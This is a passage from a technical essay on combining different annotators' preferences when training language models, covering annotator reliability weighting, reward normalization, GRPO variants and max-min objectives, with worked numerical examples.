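Disagreement causes a more serious problem. Ana's log-odds for the short reply are about +3 and Ben's are about −1, so the formula would make Ben's β negative, which Freedman and colleagues' model doesn't allow. If Ana and Ben each compare the replies 100 times, the best fit under a shared reward is that the short reply is better and Ben chooses at random, with β = 0. Treating Ana as random would fit much worse, because she is so consistent.

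Even if four annotators chose as Ben does, the best fit would still be that Ana is right and the four are guessing. Five would reverse the result. With four, both pooled training and the sum of fitted rewards would favour the long reply. In a real dataset Ben would probably agree with Ana on many other pairs, so his estimated β would not fall to zero. But it would still be too low, and he would lose influence even on subjects where he shares everyone's preferences and chooses carefully.

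A developer can test part of the shared-reward assumption, much as Swait and Louviere did for groups of consumers. If the assumption holds, the ratio of two annotators' log-odds is the same on every pair of replies. A ratio of 3 on replies about email and ½ on replies about recipes would rule it out. A constant ratio, however, could still mean that one annotator has stronger preferences rather than less noise.

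Freedman and colleagues deliberately leave out differences in values. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) addresses those differences by fitting a separate reward to each annotator, with β fixed at 1, and then using the fitted rewards to vote on the candidate responses. Fixing β is harmless because the votes use only each annotator's ranking.

### How RE-PO reweights labels

*RE-PO* brings the reliability model to language-model training. It uses expectation-maximization, the same alternating approach as Dawid and Skene, with two steps:

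1. **Estimate whether each label is correct.** Let q be the probability, under the current model, that the response the annotator chose is the better one. The probability that the label is correct is then w = qη_i / [ qη_i + (1 − q)(1 − η_i) ].
2. **Update the model and the reliabilities.** Train the model with weight w on the label and weight 1 − w on its opposite. Then set η_i to the average w across annotator i's labels.

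In practice, *RE-PO* updates each annotator's reliability, η_i, after each small batch of data. In the main experiments, every η_i starts at 0.9 and moves a tenth of the way towards the batch average with each update.

Suppose an annotator with η = 0.8 chooses a response that the model gives only a 0.1 probability of being better. Then

w = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31.

The loss now puts 69% of its weight on the response the annotator rejected. Training still pushes the model towards the annotator's choice, because the model already gives the rejected response a probability of 90%. The net push on the reward gap is w − q, or about 0.21, which is less than a quarter of the 1 − q, or 0.9, in ordinary DPO. *RE-PO* describes labels with a low w as reversing the direction of training, but that doesn't happen here.

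Continued disagreement reduces that strength further. Suppose the model stays fixed and is 90% confident about every pair, and the annotator agrees with it half the time. The agreeing labels get w = 0.97 and the others get 0.31, so η falls from 0.8 to 0.64. The next two updates lower it to 0.55 and 0.52, and it approaches ½, where the annotator's labels have no effect. If the annotator disagrees with the model on more than half of the pairs, η eventually falls below ½, and each label then pushes the model away from the annotator's choice.

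*RE-PO* proves that these updates find each annotator's true reliability if the model's probabilities match the true preferences exactly and are not all ½. In a test that simulated annotators by adding random errors to GPT-4o's labels, the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones. The test counted every disagreement with GPT-4o as an error, so it could not show how the method rates an annotator who disagrees for a reason.

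Suppose the shared reward depends only on accuracy, but one annotator also values brevity, giving it 1.7 times the weight of accuracy, and applies this standard without error. If accuracy and brevity are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, the annotator will disagree with the shared ranking on a third of pairs. When the model predicts the shared ranking with high confidence, the annotator's estimated η is 0.67, the same as for someone who shares the ranking but clicks the wrong button a third of the time.

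### Removing errors or removing dissent

The main test of *RE-PO* on identified human annotators uses MultiPref. The researchers trained two models, each once with ordinary DPO and once with *RE-PO*, which estimated a separate η for each of the 227 annotators. They scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares each answer with a reference answer. *RE-PO* raised the length-corrected win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. The gains were similar with a different language model as judge.

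Most annotators ended up with an η close to 1, but a tail had much lower values. The tail remained when the researchers changed the starting assumption about reliability from 0.80 to 0.99, so it reflects something in the data. *RE-PO* calls these annotators noisy, but the method measures how far their labels depart from the trained model's preferences, and unusual taste would produce the same departure.

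The benchmark can't show whether the annotators in the tail were careless or had consistent preferences that the judge doesn't share. Giving them less weight should produce better answers if they were careless, but it should produce answers that the judge rates higher in both cases. Using a second language model as judge helps only if its preferences differ from the first one's.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from telling annotators apart. On a dataset without annotator identities, *RE-PO* treated all labels as coming from one annotator and still raised Mistral-7B's length-corrected win rate from 28.5% to 35.5%. Changing the starting η from 0.9 to 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 cut that gain from 7 points to between 2 and 3. The MultiPref experiment did not test a single η shared by all annotators, so it doesn't show how much the individual estimates add.

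Some of the labels that *RE-PO* rates as unreliable are clearly wrong. In one example, the task was to classify a text about a film with a single number. Both responses began with the right number, but the preferred one went on to classify a series of unrelated texts, some incorrectly. *RE-PO* estimated a 4% chance that this label was correct. But the example comes from the dataset without annotator identities, so it doesn't show why the MultiPref annotators in the tail disagreed.

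How researchers describe disagreement affects what they do about it. *RE-PO* cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of preference pairs in modern datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent. Freedman and colleagues cite three well-known projects in which annotators and researchers disagreed on 23% to 37% of comparisons. Both figures could largely reflect the same phenomenon, but only the first description implies that someone should correct it.

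A useful test would be to fit a reward to half of each low-reliability annotator's labels and use it to predict the other half. If it predicts them better than the shared reward does, the annotator has a consistent taste of their own. Developers could also ask these annotators to compare the two trained models' answers. Their earlier labels probably contained errors if they prefer the model trained with less weight on those labels, but if they prefer the other model, *RE-PO* has probably removed dissent.

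If all annotators want the same thing, the noisy ones should count for less, because their labels contain less information about it. But if annotators want different things and the aim is to add up their utilities, a noisy annotator's fitted reward is too small and should be scaled up. Tom, who was tired when he labelled, needed his rewards multiplied by five, but a method that assumes a shared reward would reduce his influence further.

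Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β might correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, and that a system using them could stop asking some groups for feedback. They suggest checking the estimates for demographic bias. Under a shared reward, groups with unusual preferences are most at risk, however carefully their members choose.

### Letting noise vary by topic, group or comparison

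A single β per person is too simple for an annotator who knows contract law but not medicine. Liu and colleagues describe one extension that gives each annotator a different rationality for each type of prompt, and another that predicts rationality from characteristics such as demographic background. Both still assume a shared reward, so an annotator who cares about legal answers but not recipes will look like a poor judge of recipes, and a demographic group with distinctive tastes may look irrational.

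Other researchers let the reward vary as well. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, group labels by the values behind them, such as care or justice. Each value group k has its own reward r_k and its own temperature T_k, and the probability of preferring y is

σ( [r_k(y) − r_k(y′)] / T_k ).

A higher temperature means noisier choices, so 1/T_k corresponds to β. The groups contain labels rather than people, so one annotator's labels can fall into different groups on different questions.

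On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, this model predicted 64% of preferences correctly, compared with 61% for a model that ignored values. Across six datasets, most of them about harm or moral judgement, it also predicted minority labels better than nearly all the alternatives. Parappan and Henao conclude that minority labels often become systematic once we account for values. This is some evidence against treating them as errors, although part of the gain may come from giving the model the value group of each test label as an input.

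When groups can have different rewards, their temperatures do not measure noise. A shared reward would fix the scale, but without one, the split between the size of a group's rewards and its temperature depends on how the researchers build and train the model.

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) needs no information about annotators. Ordinary DPO multiplies every reward gap by the same constant, while MixDPO draws a separate multiplier b for each comparison from a distribution learned during training. The probability of the recorded choice is then the average of σ(bΔ) over that distribution, where Δ is the reward gap before multiplication.

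On PRISM, this raised the win rate of a small model, Pythia-2.8B, from 51% to between 60% and 62%, depending on the type of distribution. On Anthropic's data, one distribution helped slightly, while the other lowered the same model's win rate from 69% to 58%. The multipliers varied less on Anthropic's data than on PRISM or Community Alignment. Imai and colleagues interpret this variation as a measure of how much preference strength differs within a dataset.

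That interpretation is hard to establish from single, anonymous choices. Since every comparison has its own b, the method in effect replaces the logistic curve with a different one. Suppose b is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3. At Δ = 1, people pick the better response 79% of the time. At Δ = 4, they pick the worse one 6% of the time, whereas a logistic curve that also gives 79% at Δ = 1 would predict 0.5%. More variation in b helps to explain choices that go strongly against the shared reward. People with weak preferences could make such choices, but careless clicks or strong preferences for the other response would look the same.

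MixDPO attributes nearly all of them to weak preferences. In the example, when someone picks the worse response at Δ = 4, the probability that b was 0.5 is more than 99.9%. The method therefore gives someone who strongly disagrees the same weight as someone who hardly cares. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that it models how strongly people respond to a shared notion of quality, not disagreement about what quality is. They also report gains for demographic subgroups on PRISM, but they measure these gains by the difference in log probability between preferred and rejected responses, which can also grow because training moves the model further from where it started.

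### Asking the same person again

Asking annotators the same question twice helps to separate inconsistency from disagreement. Suppose 60% of annotators pick y over y′. Everyone might be unsure and pick y with a probability of 60%, or 60% of people might always pick y and the others never do. One answer per person can't distinguish these cases. If everyone answers again, about 52% will repeat their original choice in the first case and 100% will in the second. This assumes that people don't answer from memory.

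Few preference datasets repeat questions, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-repeats in *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. Its creators chose prompts that people were likely to disagree about. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent requests in different words, and compared each annotator's two ratings within each pair.

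| Request | Average ratings of the two versions | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6 and 6 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app for security research | 48 and 49 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 80 and 65 | 24% |

Across the three pairs, 71% of ratings differed by at most 15 points, 12% by 16 to 30 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave the reactor request 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. In four other pairs, one prompt was clearly worse by the researchers' criteria, and 8% of annotators rated the milder one at least 15 points more harmful.

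Inconsistency therefore varies in degree and depends on the question as well as the person. Almost everyone was consistent about the harmless request. A single reliability score would make the same annotator look dependable or careless depending on which prompts they received. The average reactor rating also fell by 15 points when the wording changed. The models above treat errors as independent between annotators, but if many people react to a phrase in the same way, their reaction looks like a shared preference, and collecting more annotators will not average it out.

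Inconsistency should also be separated from disagreement because the two seem to relate differently to personal traits. *PluriHarms* found that education and experience of toxic content help to explain how people's harm ratings differ. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explain almost none of the differences in how consistent people are. If this holds more widely, reliability estimates based on agreement with a shared reward will tend to penalize particular groups, while estimates based on repeated questions mostly will not. I would trust the second kind more, even though it requires extra annotation.

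Annotators can be consistent and still interpret a question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one person who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could give the same answers each time a question was repeated, so their disagreement would look like a difference in values. Detecting the difference in interpretation requires asking them how they understand the word.

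Repeating a question also cannot distinguish noise from a weak preference, since it only makes the estimated choice rate more precise. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone gave the same exchange clearly different scores. They judged that 25 involved content, such as a greeting, about which nobody would have a real preference. They could not have determined this from the scores alone, so they had to read each exchange and decide what a person might plausibly care about.

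## Rescaling each annotator's rewards before adding them

Asking people the same question twice, or reading each exchange to judge what was at stake, takes a lot of work. An easier approach is normalization, which makes everyone's rewards the same size before they are added. The developer divides each annotator's rewards by some statistic of those rewards, so that the statistic becomes equal for everyone.

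| Rule | Divide each person's rewards by | What becomes equal between people |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Their highest reward minus their lowest | The distance from worst response to best |
| Variance | Their standard deviation | The typical distance from a person's own average |
| Maximum | Their highest reward | The height of the best response above zero |

Someone who is indifferent between all the responses keeps their rewards as they are, since dividing by zero is impossible.

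In the example with three annotators and three policies, annotator 1's rewards have a range of 6 and the other two annotators' rewards each have a range of 1, so range normalization gives annotator 1 a relative weight of 1/6. The standard deviations are 2.49 for annotator 1 and 0.43 for each of the others, so variance normalization gives annotator 1 a relative weight of 0.17. Both weights are below the threshold of 1/4, so B (long replies) wins under either rule. A wins when the developer adds the raw rewards.

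Maximum normalization gives the same result as range normalization here, but only because each person's least favourite policy has a reward of zero. If we add 94 to annotator 1's rewards, they become 100, 94 and 98. Dividing by 100 shrinks the gap between best and worst to 0.06, and annotator 1 loses nearly all influence. Maximum normalization therefore makes the weights depend on the unknown zero point.

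Unlike the unadjusted sum, range normalization attributes every difference in range to how noisily annotators choose. It gives the right total if everyone's best and worst responses are equally far apart in utility, which would mean that annotator 1's β is six times the others'.

### The argument for equal ranges

Economists call the sum of range-normalized utilities relative utilitarianism. In its best-known defence, *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), Dhillon and Mertens start from the impossibility theorem and ask which of its conditions to give up. Suppose Ana prefers x to y, Ben prefers y to x, and we want to say that Ana's preference is stronger. If our only evidence is what people prefer, we can support that claim only by looking at how Ana and Ben rank x and y against other options. A rule that uses such evidence violates independence. Dhillon and Mertens weaken independence, mainly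 by no longer requiring society to ignore how strongly people feel, and prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that meets the remaining conditions.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, reach similar rules with simpler conditions. They call an option comparable to a set of others if each person ranks it no higher than their best option in the set and no lower than their worst, and so would be indifferent between it and some lottery over the set. They require that such options not affect how society ranks the rest. A person's scale can then depend only on their best and worst options, and treating people alike sets the worst to 0 and the best to 1 for everyone.

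This leaves open which set the extremes come from. Peitler and Schlag prove one theorem for the menu (the options actually available) and another for all possible options. Both theorems require at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people. An example they take from David Pearce shows how much the choice of set matters. Four kindergarten children would each get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y. Under x, a fifth child would die of an illness that y would cure.

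If x and y are the only options, every child's gap becomes 1, so range normalization amounts to a majority vote and x wins four to one. If the set also includes, for each of the other four children, an outcome in which that child dies, losing one toy becomes a tiny fraction of each of their ranges, perhaps 0.001. The fifth child's gap stays close to 1, so y wins easily. The normalized sum gives the humane answer only when the set includes outcomes bad enough to make losing a toy a small part of a child's range.

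### The argument for equal variances

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue for normalizing by variance instead. They look for the rule that gives each party equal say. They mainly study how someone unsure which moral theory is right should weigh the theories, but they think the same arguments bear on comparisons between people.

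Normalizing by range does badly by this standard because it ignores everything between the extremes. Suppose there are 100 responses. Paula likes half of them and dislikes the other half, with rewards of 1 and 0. Quentin loves one response, hates one, and gives the other 98 a reward of 0.5. Both have a range of 1. But when two responses are picked at random, Paula's rewards for them differ by 1 about half the time, while Quentin's are usually equal. Variance normalization corrects for this by making Quentin's rewards about seven times as large relative to Paula's.

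The first formal argument is geometric. We can treat a person's rewards for n responses as a point in n-dimensional space. Someone who is indifferent between all the responses lies on the line where all the coordinates are equal, and has no influence on the result. We could therefore measure a person's say by how far they are from that line. The nearest point on it has every coordinate equal to the person's average reward m, so the distance is

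√( Σ_y [r_i(y) − m]² ),

which is √n times the standard deviation. Giving everyone equal distance means giving everyone equal variance. The result depends on using ordinary straight-line distance. If we measure distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate, equal say leads to range normalization, and if we add up the absolute differences, it leads to equalizing the average distance from the median.

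Their other argument, based on voting power, is that a small increase in a person's weight should raise that person's expected utility on the normalized scale by the same amount for everyone. Only variance normalization achieves this. If we count how often the extra weight changes the decision, but not how much the change matters, we get a different rule, which equalizes the average gap between two random options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer variance because it follows from the most natural version of both arguments, though they describe the conclusion as tentative.

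### When people really do have more at stake

Giving everyone equal say is hard to defend as a way to measure welfare when some people have more at stake than others. If the responses differ only in formatting, range normalization gives a blind user who relies on a screen reader the same reward gap between the best and worst responses as everyone else. In the example, if β = 1 for all three annotators, choosing B instead of A lowers total utility from 6 to 2.

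The opposite error occurs when someone barely cares. An annotator who clicks at random on 100 comparisons of two replies will typically have a fitted gap of about 0.2 in favor of one of them by chance. Range normalization stretches this gap to 1, so it counts as much as Ana's preference for short replies. The unadjusted sum gives random clicking little weight.

Normalization is most justified when an annotator's rewards span a small range because the annotator was tired. Tom's fitted rewards for bullet points, prose and a mix were 0, 0.8 and 0.5, and Carla's were 4, 0 and 2.5. After range normalization, the mix wins with a total of 1.25, while the other two layouts score 1 each. This is the right result if Tom's range is smaller because he was tired, but not if he cares less than Carla about the layout.

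Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three claims that someone might make for a normalization. The first is that it describes how people's utilities truly compare. The second is that it deliberately overrides the true comparison, so that a person with extremely strong preferences does not decide everything. The third is that it provides a fair way to reach agreement where no true comparison exists. The objection about stakes most damages the first claim. A developer who makes the second or third has to defend a principle of fairness, and shouldn't describe the result as maximizing total utility.

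### How one bad response can change the winner

Suppose the developer adds a policy D that answers entirely in capital letters. Annotators 1 and 2 give D a reward of 0, the same as their least favourite policy so far. Annotator 3 hates capitals and gives it −4. Nobody wants the developer to deploy D, but annotator 3's range grows from 1 to 5, so each of annotator 3's rewards now counts for a fifth as much.

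| Range-normalized total | A (short) | B (long) | C (medium) | D (capitals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without D | 1 | 2 | 1.67 | – |
| With D | 1 | 1.2 | 1.51 | −0.8 |

The winner changes from B to C. Annotator 3 strongly prefers B to C, but that preference now counts for less because annotator 3 also has a strong opinion about something else. Variance normalization also switches the winner to C, because annotator 3's standard deviation rises from 0.43 to 1.94.

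*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits Kenneth Arrow with noticing in 1951 that adding or deleting inferior options can affect range normalization. Dhillon and Mertens deal with this by assuming that the set of options is wide enough to include each person's best and worst conceivable options. That assumption suits a theory of social welfare better than a training set, because developers normally collect comparisons between responses from existing models, and most of those responses are tolerable. An annotator's worst response in the data may also depend on which prompts they were given. The fitted rewards of the two responses that set an annotator's range are also the most sensitive to the number of labels and to the penalty on large values.

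The developer must also choose whether to normalize separately for each prompt or once across all of them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call these the narrow and broad versions. The narrow version gives an annotator's preference between two recipes as much weight as their preference between safe and dangerous medical advice. It can also produce cycles. If three people rank three options A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, and their rewards are range-normalized over two options at a time, the totals rank A above B, B above C and C above A. The broad version avoids both problems, but the developer has to decide which prompts and responses belong in the set and how often each should count. According to the essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no normalization is independent of irrelevant alternatives if it respects unanimous preferences and gives nobody the power of a dictator. A better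 statistic therefore won't remove the dependence on the reference set.

The same rules work on other measures of preference strength, such as a person's willingness to pay divided by its standard deviation, and the same objections apply.

### Using win probabilities as rewards

Scale also causes trouble when one model learns to adapt to each user. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train a network to summarize a few of a user's comparisons as a vector z. A shared reward model then predicts the reward r(y, z), and a shared policy also takes z as input. The researchers found that different values of z produced rewards of vastly different sizes. This makes the shared policy harder to train, because users with large rewards dominate the updates, and makes it hard to find the situations in which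 users disagree most.

They attribute the drift to the missing scale. Their example, that rewards of 100 and 50 fit a preference exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0, changes only the zero point, because the gap is 50 in both cases. A better example would compare rewards of 100 and 50 with rewards of 20 and 10. The gaps of 50 and 10 predict different choice rates, but both rates exceed 99.99%. In one of their tests, a maze, the simulated users always prefer the position closer to their goal. With labels that consistent, the loss barely changes once the gaps are large, so the size of each user's rewards depends mostly on details of training.

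Their remedy is to replace each reward with an expected win probability:

r′(y, z) = mean over y′ of σ( r(y, z) − r(y′, z) ).

This is the chance that the user would prefer y to a response drawn from the data, so it always lies between 0 and 1. Poddar and colleagues compared it with three alternatives in the maze, where the policy steers a point towards whichever location the user prefers.

| Scaling method | Result in the maze |
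|---|---|
| None | Decent, but below win probability |
| Divide by the mean reward | Catastrophic |
| Divide by the maximum reward | Decent, but below win probability |
| Expected win probability | Highest success rate |

The arbitrary zero point may explain why dividing by the mean worked so badly. If annotator 1's rewards come out as 2, −4 and 0 instead of 6, 0 and 4, their mean is −0.67, and dividing by this negative number reverses the ranking. In a second task, moving a box with a robot arm, dividing by the maximum did about as well as using win probabilities.

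Poddar and colleagues argue that the new rewards have a consistent scale for all users because they are probabilities. The rewards do all lie between 0 and 1, but different users' rewards can still fall in very different parts of that range. Here are the win probabilities for the three annotators, counting a policy's comparison with itself as one half.

| | A (short) | B (long) | C (medium) | Highest minus lowest |
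|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Annotator 2 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Annotator 3 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| **Sum** | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.53 | |

Annotator 1's spread is now 2.6 times annotator 2's instead of 6 times, so the method reduces the difference in scale without removing it. It compresses large rewards more than small ones. Doubling annotator 1's original rewards would raise their spread only from 0.62 to 0.66, so a user with large rewards can gain little more influence. Halving annotator 2's would cut their spread nearly in half, to 0.12, which means a hesitant user can still lose most of their influence.

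The sums in the last row are the same total win rates that determine the ranking in pooled training. Adding up everyone's win probabilities would therefore choose A and reproduce the Borda count of the pooled comparisons, even though each person's reward was fitted separately. Poddar and colleagues don't add them up, because they give each user a separate policy.

### Normalization inside the training algorithm

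Some training algorithms normalize rewards even when the developer hasn't decided to. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now a common way to train language models, the model writes several responses to a prompt and the algorithm gives response k the advantage

Â_k = (R_k − μ_G) / σ_G.

Here R_k is the reward of response k, and μ_G and σ_G are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in that group of responses. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to σ_G to avoid dividing by zero.)

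If each group of responses is scored with one user's rewards, GRPO is the narrow form of variance normalization. Multiplying that user's rewards by ten multiplies the numerator and denominator of the advantage by ten, so the advantage stays the same. Differences between prompts in the size of the reward gap also disappear. If Ana's rewards for two replies differ by 0.1 on one prompt and by 3 on another, the advantages are +1 and −1 on both.

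Adding everyone's rewards before applying GRPO to the total preserves each person's relative weight. In the three-annotator example, the raw totals of 6, 2 and 5 become advantages of about 0.98, −1.37 and 0.39, and A still comes first.

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, propose a variant named P-GRPO. They sort users into preference groups and keep a running mean μ_p and standard deviation σ_p of all the rewards that group p has produced during training. The advantage becomes

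Ã_k = (R_k − μ_p) / σ_p = (σ_G / σ_p) Â_k + (μ_G − μ_p) / σ_p.

The second form comes from writing R_k − μ_p as (R_k − μ_G) + (μ_G − μ_p) and dividing by σ_p. The factor σ_G/σ_p compares the spread of rewards on this prompt with the group's usual spread. In Ana's case, this factor gives the prompt with a gap of 3 thirty times the weight of the prompt with a gap of 0.1. The other term, (μ_G − μ_p)/σ_p, is positive when the responses to this prompt are better than the group's average.

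Subtracting a constant from all rewards doesn't change the expected direction of training. Leaving aside the algorithm's limits on large updates, P-GRPO therefore trains the model to increase the sum of rewards after each group's rewards are divided by σ_p. This is the broad form of variance normalization. A group can treat some prompts as more important than others, but no group can have more at stake overall than another.

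Wang and colleagues say that GRPO favours some groups over others, and illustrate this with rewards of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A group whose responses pass half the time has an average absolute advantage of 1, while groups with pass rates of 10% or 90% have 0.6. But the P-GRPO formula gives the same numbers, because with these rewards μ_p is the pass rate and σ_p is the corresponding standard deviation. The two methods differ only when a group's pass rate varies between prompts, or by chance between small batches of responses.

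The main test of P-GRPO uses MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings. The model sees a user's age, gender, occupation and viewing history and has to pick which of four films the user watched next. P-GRPO got 65.77% right and GRPO 63.79%. A separate comparison on the same dataset also included variational preference learning and stratified GRPO, which normalizes within each preference group but only over the current batch.

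| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst groups |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Stratified GRPO | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

Sorting users into meaningful groups seems to account for most of the gain. P-GRPO's accuracy was 73.0% with all users in one group and 72.0% with users assigned to groups at random, about the same as ordinary GRPO. Splitting users into 50 groups lowered accuracy to 74.1% and widened the gap between the best and worst groups to 27 points, probably because small groups supply too few rewards to estimate σ_p reliably.

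These improvements in training are real, but they are little evidence of whether the method compares people correctly. The reward is mainly 1 for the right film and 0 for a wrong one, so everyone's rewards were on the same scale from the start. Each user also gets their own recommendation, so no group has to give anything up for another.

### Measuring rewards from a reference response

A nonlinear transformation can limit the influence of very high rewards without dividing by a person's spread. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive one from a definition of success. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reward of the reference. They want the tuned model to favour responses in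 proportion to

π_0(y | x) · σ( r(x, y) − r_ref(x) )^(1/τ).

The usual objective with reward u produces π_0 exp(u/τ), apart from the normalizing constant. The two match if

u(x, y) = log σ( r(x, y) − r_ref(x) ).

The transformed reward u rises almost one for one with the original reward well below the reference, then flattens out above it and never exceeds 0. If people prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, training on raw rewards with τ = 1 raises the odds of the second against the first by a factor of 10. Training on u raises them by a factor of 1.01. The policy is therefore rewarded less for tiny improvements that the reward model probably can't measure.

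Rewards must be centred on a reference because each prompt's rewards include an unknown constant, which would otherwise affect the results of a curved function. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model and used the 85th percentile of their rewards.

They add the transformed rewards for different properties. If judgements of the properties are independent for a given response, the sum is the log probability that the response is good on all of them. Suppose one response beats the references 90% of the time on each of two properties, while another beats them 45% of the time on one property and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards add up to the same total, but the transformed sum is higher for the first response, since 0.9 × 0.9 is about 1.8 times 0.45 × 0.99.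 In tests on Anthropic's data, the transformed sum improved helpfulness and harmlessness together at every strength of the KL penalty.

A developer could apply the same formula to annotators instead of properties. The best policy would then be the one with the highest probability that every annotator prefers it to the reference. The probabilities for the three annotators are as follows.

| Reference | A (short) | B (long) | C (medium) | Winner |
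|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.5% | 0.1% | 4.5% | A |
| B | 7.2% | 12.5% | 13.7% | C |
| C | 12.3% | 0.7% | 12.5% | C |

The choice of reference changes both the winner and the effect of a large reward scale. An annotator can gain at most log 2, or about 0.69, from moving above the reference, but there is no limit to how much they can lose by moving below it. With A as the reference, annotator 1's strong dislike of long replies works almost as a veto. With B as the reference, the same annotator's enthusiasm for short replies adds at most 0.69, and doubling it would make almost no difference. The transformation removes the unknown zero point but not the scale, so a large scale still gives an annotator more influence, mainly to block options rather than promote them.

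Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, tested a related curve, with a steeper line below a threshold and a logarithm above it. They applied it only to the harmlessness reward, doubling the penalty below the threshold. A language model acting as judge preferred the resulting model to one trained on the plain sum in 75% of untied comparisons for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness. They set the threshold at a raw reward of 0 after trying several values. The zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward is arbitrary unless someone fixes it, so the same threshold could be lenient with one reward model and strict with another.

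## Max-min objectives and the choice of scale

An arbitrary zero point matters even more under the max-min objective, because a developer has to identify the worst-off group before helping it. Max-min is appealing because a majority cannot outvote a small minority.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied this objective to language models. The method works as follows:

1. Start with one reward model per group. Assign each annotator to the group whose model gives the highest probability to all of that annotator's choices, then refit each model to its own annotators' comparisons. Repeat until the process converges.
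2. Estimate the average reward that each group's model gives to the current policy's responses.
3. Update the policy towards the reward of the group with the lowest average, with the usual KL penalty, and return to step 2.

The first step is a form of expectation-maximization in which each annotator belongs wholly to one group. The whole procedure aims to maximize

min_k E[ r_k(x, y) ] − τ KL( π ‖ π_0 ),

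where r_k is group k's fitted reward. Step 2 compares these rewards as they stand, and the algorithm has no step for putting them on a common scale.

### The first experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Four-fifths of the simulated annotators preferred film reviews with positive sentiment, and the rest preferred short ones. A model trained on one pooled reward wrote positive reviews but did not keep them short. The max-min model's reviews were both positive and short.

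A larger test with Tulu2-7B used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from pairs of groups with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a pooled reward model correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group had ten times as many annotators, the model predicted 72% of that group's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4 also compared the tuned models' answers with the original model's, and the table gives the win rates for both groups in each of three tests.

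| Training | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% and 60.0% | 54.5% and 56.0% | 57.8% and 55.6% |
| Pooled, equal groups | 56.0% and 52.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 55.9% and 52.6% |
| Pooled, ten to one | 55.1% and 45.1% | 54.0% and 46.0% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

Chakraborty and colleagues seem to have trained the max-min model on equal groups, so the second row is the closest comparison. Most of the model's differences from that row are small for a test with 50 prompts, where a single win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The harm to minorities from pooling unequal groups is clearer. Because the same model simulated every annotator, the groups probably chose with similar consistency, so the tests provide little evidence about groups with different reward scales.

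The paper also proves, in what it calls an impossibility result, that a policy trained on one pooled reward must serve a sufficiently distinctive group worse than the best policy for that group would. The lower bound on this shortfall rises as the group's share of the population falls. But the result compares the pooled policy with one made for that group alone, and a max-min policy can't match that standard for both groups either if they want opposite things.

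### Why a larger scale brings less influence

Suppose a policy can only mix A (short replies) and B (long replies), and gives A with probability p. With each annotator's least favourite policy at zero, annotator 1's expected reward is 6p, while annotators 2 and 3 each expect 1 − p. Raising p helps annotator 1 and hurts the other two, so the lowest reward is as high as possible when

6p = 1 − p, which gives p = 1/7.

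Everyone then has an expected reward of 6/7. After range normalization, annotator 1's expected reward is p instead of 6p, and the solution is p = 1/2. Allowing medium replies as well would change neither answer. (The Nash product would give A a probability of 1/3 on both scales.)

More generally, if we multiply annotator 1's rewards by w, max-min gives A a probability of 1/(1 + 6w). Increasing w therefore makes A less likely under max-min, whereas it shifts the sum of rewards in A's favor.

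| w | Probability of A under the sum | Probability of A under max-min |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 8% |
| 1 | 100% | 14% |
| 1/6 | 0% | 50% |
| 1/12 | 0% | 67% |

A larger scale therefore raises a person's influence in a sum and lowers it under max-min. If annotator 1 gets more reward from each short reply, it takes fewer short replies to bring annotator 1 level with the others. *MPO* (2025), a paper on combining models trained for different preferences, describes max-min as a weighted sum in which the weights are always the ones that make the total lowest, so they favour whoever has the smallest rewards.

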